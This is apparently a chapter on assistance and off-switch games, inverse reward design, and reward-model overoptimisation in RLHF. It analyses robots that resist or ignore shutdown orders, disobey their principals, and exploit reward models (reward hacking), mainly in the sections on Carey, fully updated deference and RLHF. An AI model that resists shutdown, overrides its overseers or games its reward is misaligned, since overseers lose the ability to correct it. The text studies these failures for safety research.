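A robot that is certain of U waits for the person's decision only if she is perfectly rational. If she might make a mistake, the robot can only lose by asking her. Sometimes it is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

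Between these extremes, the robot's uncertainty counts in favour of waiting and the person's mistakes count against it. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the value those corrections would lose if they were independent of U.

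If designers make a robot as uncertain as possible to keep it safe, it will be more willing to wait but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the average reward was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty lowered the reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot should stop asking

A simple version of the game gives an exact threshold. The calculations in this subsection do not come from a published source. The action is worth either 10 or −10, the robot believes with probability p that it is good, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. On average:

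- acting earns 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10
- waiting earns 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, or 10(p − e)

Waiting is better than acting when p is below 1 − e, and better than switching off when p is above e. The robot should therefore act without asking once its doubt, 1 − p, is smaller than the person's error rate, e.

This rule is reliable only if p is accurate. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good, when the evidence supports only 0.6, and the person is right 95% of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting, so it bypasses the switch and acts. It earns 2 on average, which is 3.5 less than the 5.5 it would have earned by waiting.

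If this robot could override her, it would go ahead even after she pressed the switch. A press is 19 times as likely when the action is bad, so it would reduce the robot's confidence that the action is good from 99% to 84%, and going ahead would still look worthwhile. As in the block task, a single signal is too weak to overcome the strong prior. With the correct prior of 60%, the same press would leave only a 7% chance that the action was good.

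Higher stakes make the robot more careful. If a bad action did 100 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 95% to about 99.5%, and the robot with 99% confidence would wait. But this protection depends on the robot knowing how harmful the action could be, so an overconfident estimate of the harm removes it too.

The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little depends on the decision. Under that model, someone who errs 5% of the time when 10 units are at stake would err 43% of the time when 1 unit is at stake, and about once in 7,000 decisions when 30 units are at stake. A robot that learned a person's error rate from trivial choices and applied it to serious ones would trust her too little.

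### Disobeying orders

An off switch is one kind of order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's reward weights from all her orders so far and chooses the action those weights favour. The second robot's average gain over simply obeying is its autonomy advantage:

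advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot can learn what a person wants from many of her orders, even though any one of them may be a mistake. If the robot's model is correct and it acts on the mean of its belief about what she wants, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for her. The less rational she is, the larger its advantage eventually becomes, but it learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

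Obedience therefore has a drawback, but so does autonomy when the robot's list of features is wrong. In simulations with 10 possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues gave the robot either too few features or too many. The robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct list, and it still outperformed the obedient robot. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot.

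An order can look like an obvious mistake to a robot that doesn't consider a feature its owner cares about. For example, a delivery robot might consider only speed and noise. Its owner orders a certain route because it passes a letterbox. That route is exactly halfway between two others in both speed and noise, so no weights on those features make it the single best one. The robot therefore never takes it, however often she repeats the order.

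Milli and colleagues turn this into a check on the model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order separately, it finds the weights that make that order most probable and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. With the right features, they nearly always would. If the actions differ too often, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

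In the simulations, an initial period of ten orders was enough for this robot to do better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The check depends on fitting weights to the orders alone, without a prior. The supposedly optimal robot, which uses its full belief, is harder to check than this approximation because it may refuse even a first order that its model could explain, if its prior outweighs that order.

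Like the check on the robot arm, this check fails to detect a missing feature when the known features happen to explain the orders. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few, and their simulations support this as a way to keep the robot obedient.

### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a shutdown button is meant for cases in which everything else has failed. A button that works only when the designers have specified the prior and the reward function correctly fails in those cases.

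His example is a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it always takes it, whatever the person orders. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the outcome is −50. Even if the outcome in every other case were the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

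The faulty robot disobeys a shutdown order because shutting down is worth 0 and it expects at least 2 from carrying on. It is uncertain about θ, as recommended in the off-switch game, but both possibilities it considers are wrong.

Carey then tries several repairs and asks in each case whether the person has any strategy with a positive average reward:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Positive average possible? |
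|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids that place | No |
| Fixed code and a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as do the working robots | No, 0 |
| Fixed code and compensation for the reward lost by shutting down; avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
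| The same, but avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | No |

The last two designs differ only in whether the robot can make trivial use of the button's parts or of the time it would save, so Carey considers compensation too brittle. He proposes a small shutdown module that engineers could verify rigorously, and a robot with a small incentive to keep it. The module should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

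He also found a case that Milli and colleagues' check misses. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as the same, and the robot always performs the worse one. During the trial period, the person repeatedly orders the better action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, concludes that its model is sound and keeps performing the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order.

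Carey argues that giving the robot a broader prior that includes the correct reward function may not solve the problem. Reasoning over every possible world and reward function is intractable, so real robots will depend on approximations, which can also contain errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the objection with a negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward under a belief. In its setting, the agent's reward function assigns positive reward to some catastrophic states, while shutting down earns 0 forever.

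### After the robot has learned all it can

Another objection applies even to a robot whose program runs exactly as intended. A robot that defers to people because it is uncertain should defer less as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable robot would anticipate this and resist shutdown from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defends this position.

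The argument begins with the concession that uncertainty can make shutdown attractive. Suppose a robot considers two reward functions equally likely to be correct. In this example, with invented numbers, the ideal outcome for one function scores 100 if that function is correct and 0 if the other is, while a compromise scores 50 either way. If the robot shuts down, people will pursue what they want by themselves and achieve 70. The robot therefore prefers shutting down to the compromise.

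But the robot can also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which reward function is correct, and then score close to 100. Because people's knowledge is useful to it, the robot has an incentive to extract that knowledge and then carry on without them. The result may be very good if one of the two reward functions is correct, but if neither is, the robot ends up pursuing the wrong goal and has had a reason to protect itself throughout.

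Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is convinced people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to ask people their favourite colour, but once they answer, it has no reason to let them stop it.

Making the robot believe that it can't learn any more doesn't solve the problem. Arbital points out that the robot defers only if it thinks people's actions reflect the correct reward function, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If no observation could tell the robot which reward function is correct, it would act on its average estimate, as if it had a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch,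 learn what it needs to know and then decide whether to act.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He made three main points about shutdown:

- A properly designed robot starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. As long as it can learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true reward function zero probability.
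- Continuing to observe is itself an action. Unless the robot is sure that this is harmless, it has a reason to propose it and let the person decide.
- Even if the prior excludes the true reward function, it may include one so similar that acting on it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had. That would still probably be far more than they could achieve by themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, for any learning rule people currently know how to write, the average of the remaining reward functions would be far from what people value. The robot could also foresee this point and defend itself before reaching it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can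 correct.

The condition in Russell's first reply is necessary for learning the right reward function, but not sufficient. The robot also needs a model that fits the human, as the case of the two cafés showed.

His second reply relies on the theorem about a rational person. If she sometimes errs, the threshold from the earlier calculation also applies to a proposal to keep observing, so a robot that is confident enough will not ask. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to robots capable enough to predict what they will learn and to protect themselves until then, and these robots do harm only if their final estimate is badly wrong. He agrees that a perfect learning rule would produce a robot worth trusting, but says that people still could not switch it off or correct it.

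### Information the person doesn't have

So far, we have assumed that the person knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot with an accurate belief may bypass the switch even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a robot helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

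| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. With version 1.0, running the code would lose 1 on average, so she presses the switch. With version 2.0, running it would gain 2 on average, so she lets it run. Together, she and the robot earn 1 on average.

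They do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The average is then 7/4, the highest that any pair of strategies can achieve. The robot runs legacy code without waiting because she would otherwise block it when it is worth 3. If the robot could tell her which type of code it had, she could make the right choice every time, and the average would be 2 (a figure that isn't in the paper but follows from the table).

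Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these cases, giving her more information or allowing limited communication can make the best robot defer less. Neither change reduces the reward they can earn together. How often a robot defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the person. A designer also can't tell from a bypassed switch alone whether the robot had better information or was wrongly confident.

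*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot in an assistance game reliably shuts down when it should. The robot must be able to bring about the shutdown, the person must request shutdown only when it is needed, and the robot must know what she has observed. The last condition will often fail in a home, where the owner may have seen smoke in a room the robot hasn't entered.

With one robot, deference depends on a simple trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. This trade-off does not carry over directly to two robots. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) analysed two robots that could each act or ask for human supervision. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one of them sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the person became less rational.

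### Learning the person's preferences before deferring

In the original game, the robot already has its belief at the start. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot forms that belief. The person first sends the robot a message containing some of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes with different amounts of butter she prefers. The robot uses these choices to learn how much she likes each amount of butter. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function and how uncertain that estimate is. The robot then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep the best one she knows, or defer to her.

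An earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), modeled an irrational person as someone who chooses whatever is worst for her. Benavoli and colleagues instead assume that she has trouble telling similar options apart, much like a noisily rational person. They confirm that a robot helping such a person leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A model that produces a single prediction, such as a standard neural network, does not represent this uncertainty. But uncertainty is not enough, since the robot with 99% confidence was also uncertain and still didn't wait.

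*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes another problem, which arises when the robot forces a person to choose between options she can't compare, perhaps because one is better for her health and the other for her family. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets the reversal as a mistake and concludes that she is less rational than she is.

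She can lose control over the robot as a result. Suppose she errs on 5% of ordinary questions, but a third of all questions ask her to compare options she can't compare, and she answers those with a coin toss. If the robot counts half of these answers as mistakes, it estimates her error rate at 20%. By the threshold above, it would then stop asking her at 80% confidence instead of 95%. (This example is not from the paper.) Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that she can't compare the options, so the robot would have to learn incomplete preferences.

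They also propose a stricter rule for shutdown, which gives the order lexical priority. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply, and considers the task only to break ties. If obeying were one term in a weighted sum, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. For example, a robot that assigns 1,000 units to obeying would evade the order if it expected 1,001 from finishing its work. The priority depends on what the person has actually said, so the robot has no reason to provoke a shutdown order.

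Under this rule, a robot that was too confident in its estimate of her preferences could not overrule the switch. The robot would still have to recognise a shutdown order correctly, which Carey's robot with the two merged actions could not do. It would also lose some of the advantage that Milli and colleagues found in disobeying mistaken orders. A car that followed the rule would have to stop when the toddler told it to, unless its designers had also specified whose orders count.

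## A learned reward used outside the situations it was learned in

A person can press an off switch only if she sees the danger in time. A robot working where she can't see it has to rely on the reward function it already has, even in places unlike any it has seen before. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives into the lava it encounters.

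Alice's reward function worked everywhere she had tested it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the robot treat it as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. The same reasoning applies to a reward that a robot infers from behaviour, since watching someone walk round the grass in a garden provides no evidence about whether they would avoid lava.

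### A stated reward as evidence

Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote down and w the weights that describe what she really wants. M is the training environment, the one she designed for. If the robot plans with w̃ in M, its paths have certain average feature totals, such as the number of steps on grass. Call these φ̃. The robot assumes that Alice is a noisily rational designer, who is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she likes in M:

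P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same expression for every reward function she could have written, and β sets how good a designer the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the training garden is laid out like the room with the rug, but with grass in place of the rug. (This example is not from the paper.) Alice can write a reward function that sends the robot round the grass or one that sends it straight across, and she writes the first. On the same assumptions as when its owner went round the rug, the robot becomes 89% sure that she minds the grass. Neither route touches lava, so the lava total is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. If the prior treats lava and grass as unrelated, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change, however good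 a designer Alice is.

Computing Z(w) means solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the stated reward, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

### Tests in Lavaland

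Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. One robot took the stated reward literally. The other sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst case among them. The researchers counted how many runs touched lava.

In the first test, the robot had a feature for lava that was always zero in training. In the second, it had two sensors that always indicated the same terrain in training, but on lava one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. A literal robot could head for the lava because one sensor indicated the target there. The cautious robot had no reason to rely on one sensor over the other, so it went to the real target, which both sensors indicated. In both tests, the cautious robot touched lava much less often than the literal robot.

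Two harder tests removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw readings for each cell, with a different pattern for each terrain. In the first, the stated reward was a formula fitted to readings from dirt, grass and the target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because many formulas fit those terrains equally well but give lava very different values. Such disagreement could not help the robot arm with the missing feature, because the arm couldn't measure the person's distance at all. In the second test, the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and both robots did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target, and the cautious robot's linear formulas could not easily reproduce the classifier's labels.

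No human designer took part in these tests. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, a linear reward function probably could not represent what Alice wants.

### How cautious to be

Computing the posterior doesn't keep the robot off the lava unless it also plans cautiously. In the following example, which does not come from a published source, crossing a strip of lava saves 4 points compared with going round. The robot believes that lava costs nothing with a probability of 0.9 and 30 points with a probability of 0.1. Its decision depends on the rule it uses:

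| Planning rule | Value of crossing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward function | 4 | Cross |
| Mean | 1 | Cross |
| Average of the worst 80% of outcomes | 0.25 | Cross |
| Average of the worst 50% of outcomes | −2 | Go round |
| Worst case | −26 | Go round |

If the lava is harmless, going round wastes 4 points every time. Even by the robot's own belief, going round wastes 1 point on average, since acting on the mean is optimal when the robot has nothing more to learn, as in the office game. The argument for caution is that no evidence supports the 10%. The training maps contained no lava, so the number comes only from the prior. If the designer had entered 14% instead, the average penalty for lava would have been 4.2 points, and a robot acting on the mean would also have gone round.

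Worst-case planning doesn't depend on the 10%, but the robot must consider a reward function in which lava is harmful. If it samples ten reward functions from this belief, it has a 35% chance of drawing none in which lava is harmful. *Inverse Reward Design* compares finding the worst sampled reward function for the whole path with finding the worst one separately for each step. The step-by-step method worked better because it could account for lava being harmful in one sample and some other terrain being harmful in another. It is also more pessimistic, since it may combine dangers that no single reward function contains.

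The worst case also depends on what the robot compares its options with. In the table, it compares them with the way round the lava, which is worth 0 whatever the reward for lava is. The zero point of a feature is arbitrary. Shifting it never changes which option has the best mean reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. *Inverse Reward Design* tries several reference points. If the robot compares its options with its starting position, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If it compares them with its average feature totals from training, it falls back on paths like those it would have taken in training. The second choice worked best in a preliminary test, perhaps because the test maps usually still offered such paths. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the same kinds of choice for a later version of the method.

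Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. The robot averages only the worst share q of outcomes. When q is above 10%, crossing is worth 4 − 3/q points, so the robot goes round if q is below 75%. The designer still has to choose q, and the rule again depends on the untested 10%.

A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that theirs would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the posterior well. In the lava example, an answer would raise the average from 1 to 3.6, so a robot that maximises the average would accept a loss of up to 2.6 points to get it. A strict worst-case planner would accept no loss, because in its worst case the answer is that lava is harmful, and the planner would go round it anyway.

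### When higher scores mean worse answers

Developers of language assistants also use learned rewards, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each response. They then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. As the assistant changes, its responses become less like the ones people compared.

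In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation against a learned reward goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. The optimisation used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n responses and the reward model picks one.

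Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised assistant and the original one. The gold score, R, followed these formulas, with different fitted values of a and b for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The gold score first rises and then falls. In the formula for best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

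Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself and keep doing so after extra words stop helping. Very long answers are then much like Alice's lava, except that the reward model gives them a high score instead of no penalty. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. If a score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking higher scores would still improve quality, though by less than expected.

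A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret, because optimisation can select rare, overrated responses that hardly affect the average. In an invented example, a reward model is exactly right about 9,999 responses in 10,000 and overrates the remaining one by 100 points, enough to beat all the others. Its average error is only 0.01 points, but the chance that best-of-n picks an overrated response is 9.5% when n is 1,000 and 99.8% when n is 60,000.

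New comparisons can help in the same way as asking Alice about lava. If developers split the training into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons in each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and left testing it to later work. They also warn that their experiments leave out a source of error, the gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want.

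Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers should optimise with a given amount of data. For M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is one in a thousand, increasing the data from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling set by the data by about 17% (calculated here from the formula). In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. However, the mathematical model assumes that responses missing from the data are of average quality, so it does not cover cases like lava, which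 is both unfamiliar and much worse than average.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They may then use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

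cautious score = −λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ))

Here r is the score from each reward model. When λ is very large, the result is the mean, and as λ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. This simpler formula can be far too pessimistic when the scores are lopsided. In the lava example with λ at 1, it gives crossing a value of −39.5, which is lower than the worst possible result of −26. The full formula gives −23.7. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR when extreme scores make the full formula unreliable.

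None of these rules works if every reward model makes the same mistake. Suppose four models have all learned that longer answers are better, and each gives a padded answer 9 points when it deserves 2. The mean and the lowest score are both 9, and the disagreement is zero.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members differed from the start of pretraining and not only in the final stage of training. But some kinds of reward hacking, in which the assistant exploits errors in the reward model, remained because all the members made similar errors.

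Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error survives averaging. For J reward models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ,

variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging four reward models cuts the variance of their error to a quarter if their errors are unrelated. In an audit of real models, four reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would do no better than 1.8 independent ones. The audit may overstate the problem because it measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes would look like errors shared by all four.

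Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If the padded answer really deserved 9 points, the four scores would be no different. Developers need outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a verified answer. Inverse reward design has an advantage here because its belief includes every reward function in the prior that the training environment couldn't rule out, including some that treat lava as harmful. An ensemble includes only the few reward functions that training produced, and these may all give lava similar values by chance.

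In a test on school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab used an ensemble of five models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. The ensemble chose somewhat better answers than single models, and its scores for the chosen answers were less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores led to significantly better choices than the mean. With the mean, the ensemble picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 had a correct answer among the candidates (both counts are calculated from the paper's averages). *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when the language model also learns from the scores. With several evaluators, accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, but then fell while the combined score kept rising.

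### Scores with a margin of error

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict a range for each score, then adjusts the ranges on held-out examples until about 90% contain the true score. A response with a wide range would count for less during the assistant's training.

In one example, an assistant writes four responses to a request for a brief tip. A padded response gets a score of 20 and a good one gets 8, which is below the group's average of 9. The usual method, which compares each score with the group average, would train the assistant to write more like the padded response and less like the good one. A wide range around the score of 20 would remove most of that score's influence on the training.

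Pan and colleagues tested how well the ranges identify reliable scores. On the half of the examples to which each method assigned the least uncertainty, their model had a mean squared error of 0.387 on one data set, compared with 0.433 for an ensemble. On another data set, the errors were 0.013 and 0.110. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but they don't train an assistant in the reported experiments, so the results can't show this. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. Developers would need the ranges most when the assistant's responses move far from that data, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable in that case.

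In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained agents with a method that gives less weight to rewards when an ensemble disagrees or when human ratings vary. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with nine other methods. The tasks were simulated decision and control problems, so the result may not carry over to language assistants.

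### Measures that miss bad behaviour

In tests with simulated people, researchers usually measure either how close the learned weights are to the true ones or how much true reward the robot earns on a task. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that both measures can mislead.

In their example, a car-like robot has to balance short paths against smooth ones. The person gives both the same weight, 0.5. Two estimates are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Alignment measures the angle between the estimated and true weights, and 1 is a perfect match:

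| Weights on short and smooth paths | Alignment | Regret on first task | Regret on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates have the same alignment, though one has more than six times the regret of the other on the first task. The estimate with less regret on the first task does worse on the second. As in the room with the rug, an error in the weights may leave the robot's path unchanged on one task and change it on another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, regret can be arbitrarily large even when alignment is almost perfect. They also prove that a robot that earns nearly all the possible reward in training may earn almost none of it on a new task.

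To see how often this matters, the researchers compared randomly chosen weights in three settings: the car-like robot, a driving simulation and a drink-serving arm whose movements came from a real robot system. The average correlation between alignment and the share of possible reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between the shares earned in training and on new tasks was 0.44 for the car-like robot and 0.48 for driving, but 0.80 for the arm. These correlations may not apply to real learning algorithms, which would probably produce estimates closer to the truth than random weights.

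Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing a learned reward on several tasks, perhaps chosen to make the robot fail. This would catch a reward function that works in one garden but not in the next, though it would catch Alice's mistake only if a test garden contained lava.

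## A building assistant in Minecraft that keeps its uncertainty

In most of the games so far, the robot had only a few goals to choose between. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant program helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the plan, so the assistant has to start building while it is still unsure what to build. The person can correct the assistant by breaking a block.

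### What a block is worth

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Both players earn the same reward, which measures how much closer their actions bring the grid to the target house. With d for the smallest number of placements and removals still needed,

reward = d(before) − d(after)

A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1, but placing the wrong kind of block where the house needs a block earns 0.

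Under these rules, the reward adds up over positions, so the assistant can score its next move from its belief about a single position, without a probability for every complete house. On average, placing a stone block is worth P(stone) − P(empty), and breaking one is worth P(empty) − P(stone). These formulas follow from the rules but are not in the paper. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a position should hold stone, a 30% chance that it should hold wood and a 20% chance that it should be empty, placing stone there is worth 0.3 points on average.

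The assistant can help with some tasks while knowing little about the person's plan. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig out the inside without knowing what the roof will look like. It needs much more specific information to help with the final decorations.

### Predicting the house and searching ahead

The assistant's training method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero combines a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation before choosing one. This requires knowing what each move leads to and what it earns. In the building game, the first depends on what the person does next and the second on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. It chooses an action as follows:

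1. The network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the total reward still to come, the probability of each kind of block at every position in the house, and the probability of each action the person might take next.
2. The search picks an action for the assistant to try.
3. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities and works out the resulting grid.
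4. It scores both actions by averaging over the predicted houses.
5. It continues from the new grid until it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before. There, the network's estimate of future reward stands in for the rest of the game.
6. After many such simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

In the second step, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

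Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average reward that followed a in earlier simulations, π(a) is the network's probability for a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total for all actions. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors actions it has tried only a few times.

The network makes new predictions after every imagined step, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn from the person's next action. Hindsight optimisation, the method from shared control, does not account for this.

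During training, the assistant plays with a simulated person, and its network learns to predict the house, the person's actions, the reward earned and the choices the search made. An extra training term stops the network from fitting its predictions too closely to the houses it has seen most recently. The network also needs a memory. In a separate test, an assistant without one contributed −0.6% of the house, because its mistakes slightly outweighed its correct blocks, while the full version contributed 25.2%.

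### Why an ordinary learner built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the assistant learns directly from the rewards its actions bring. The reward was very noisy because it depended on the simulated person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, while doing nothing lost none, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing.

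The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and training it more on placing the right blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward if it kept the person from acting and did the work itself.

They then tested the assistants on 1,000 runs with houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share of house built by assistant |
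|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person completed more of the house and took 21% fewer actions. The assistant did just as well during the test without the search, using only the network's suggested actions. The search therefore seems to help mainly by improving training.

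### How one broken block can change the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues report that in one of the games with a human player, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. After the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the others, although nobody had programmed a rule for corrections.

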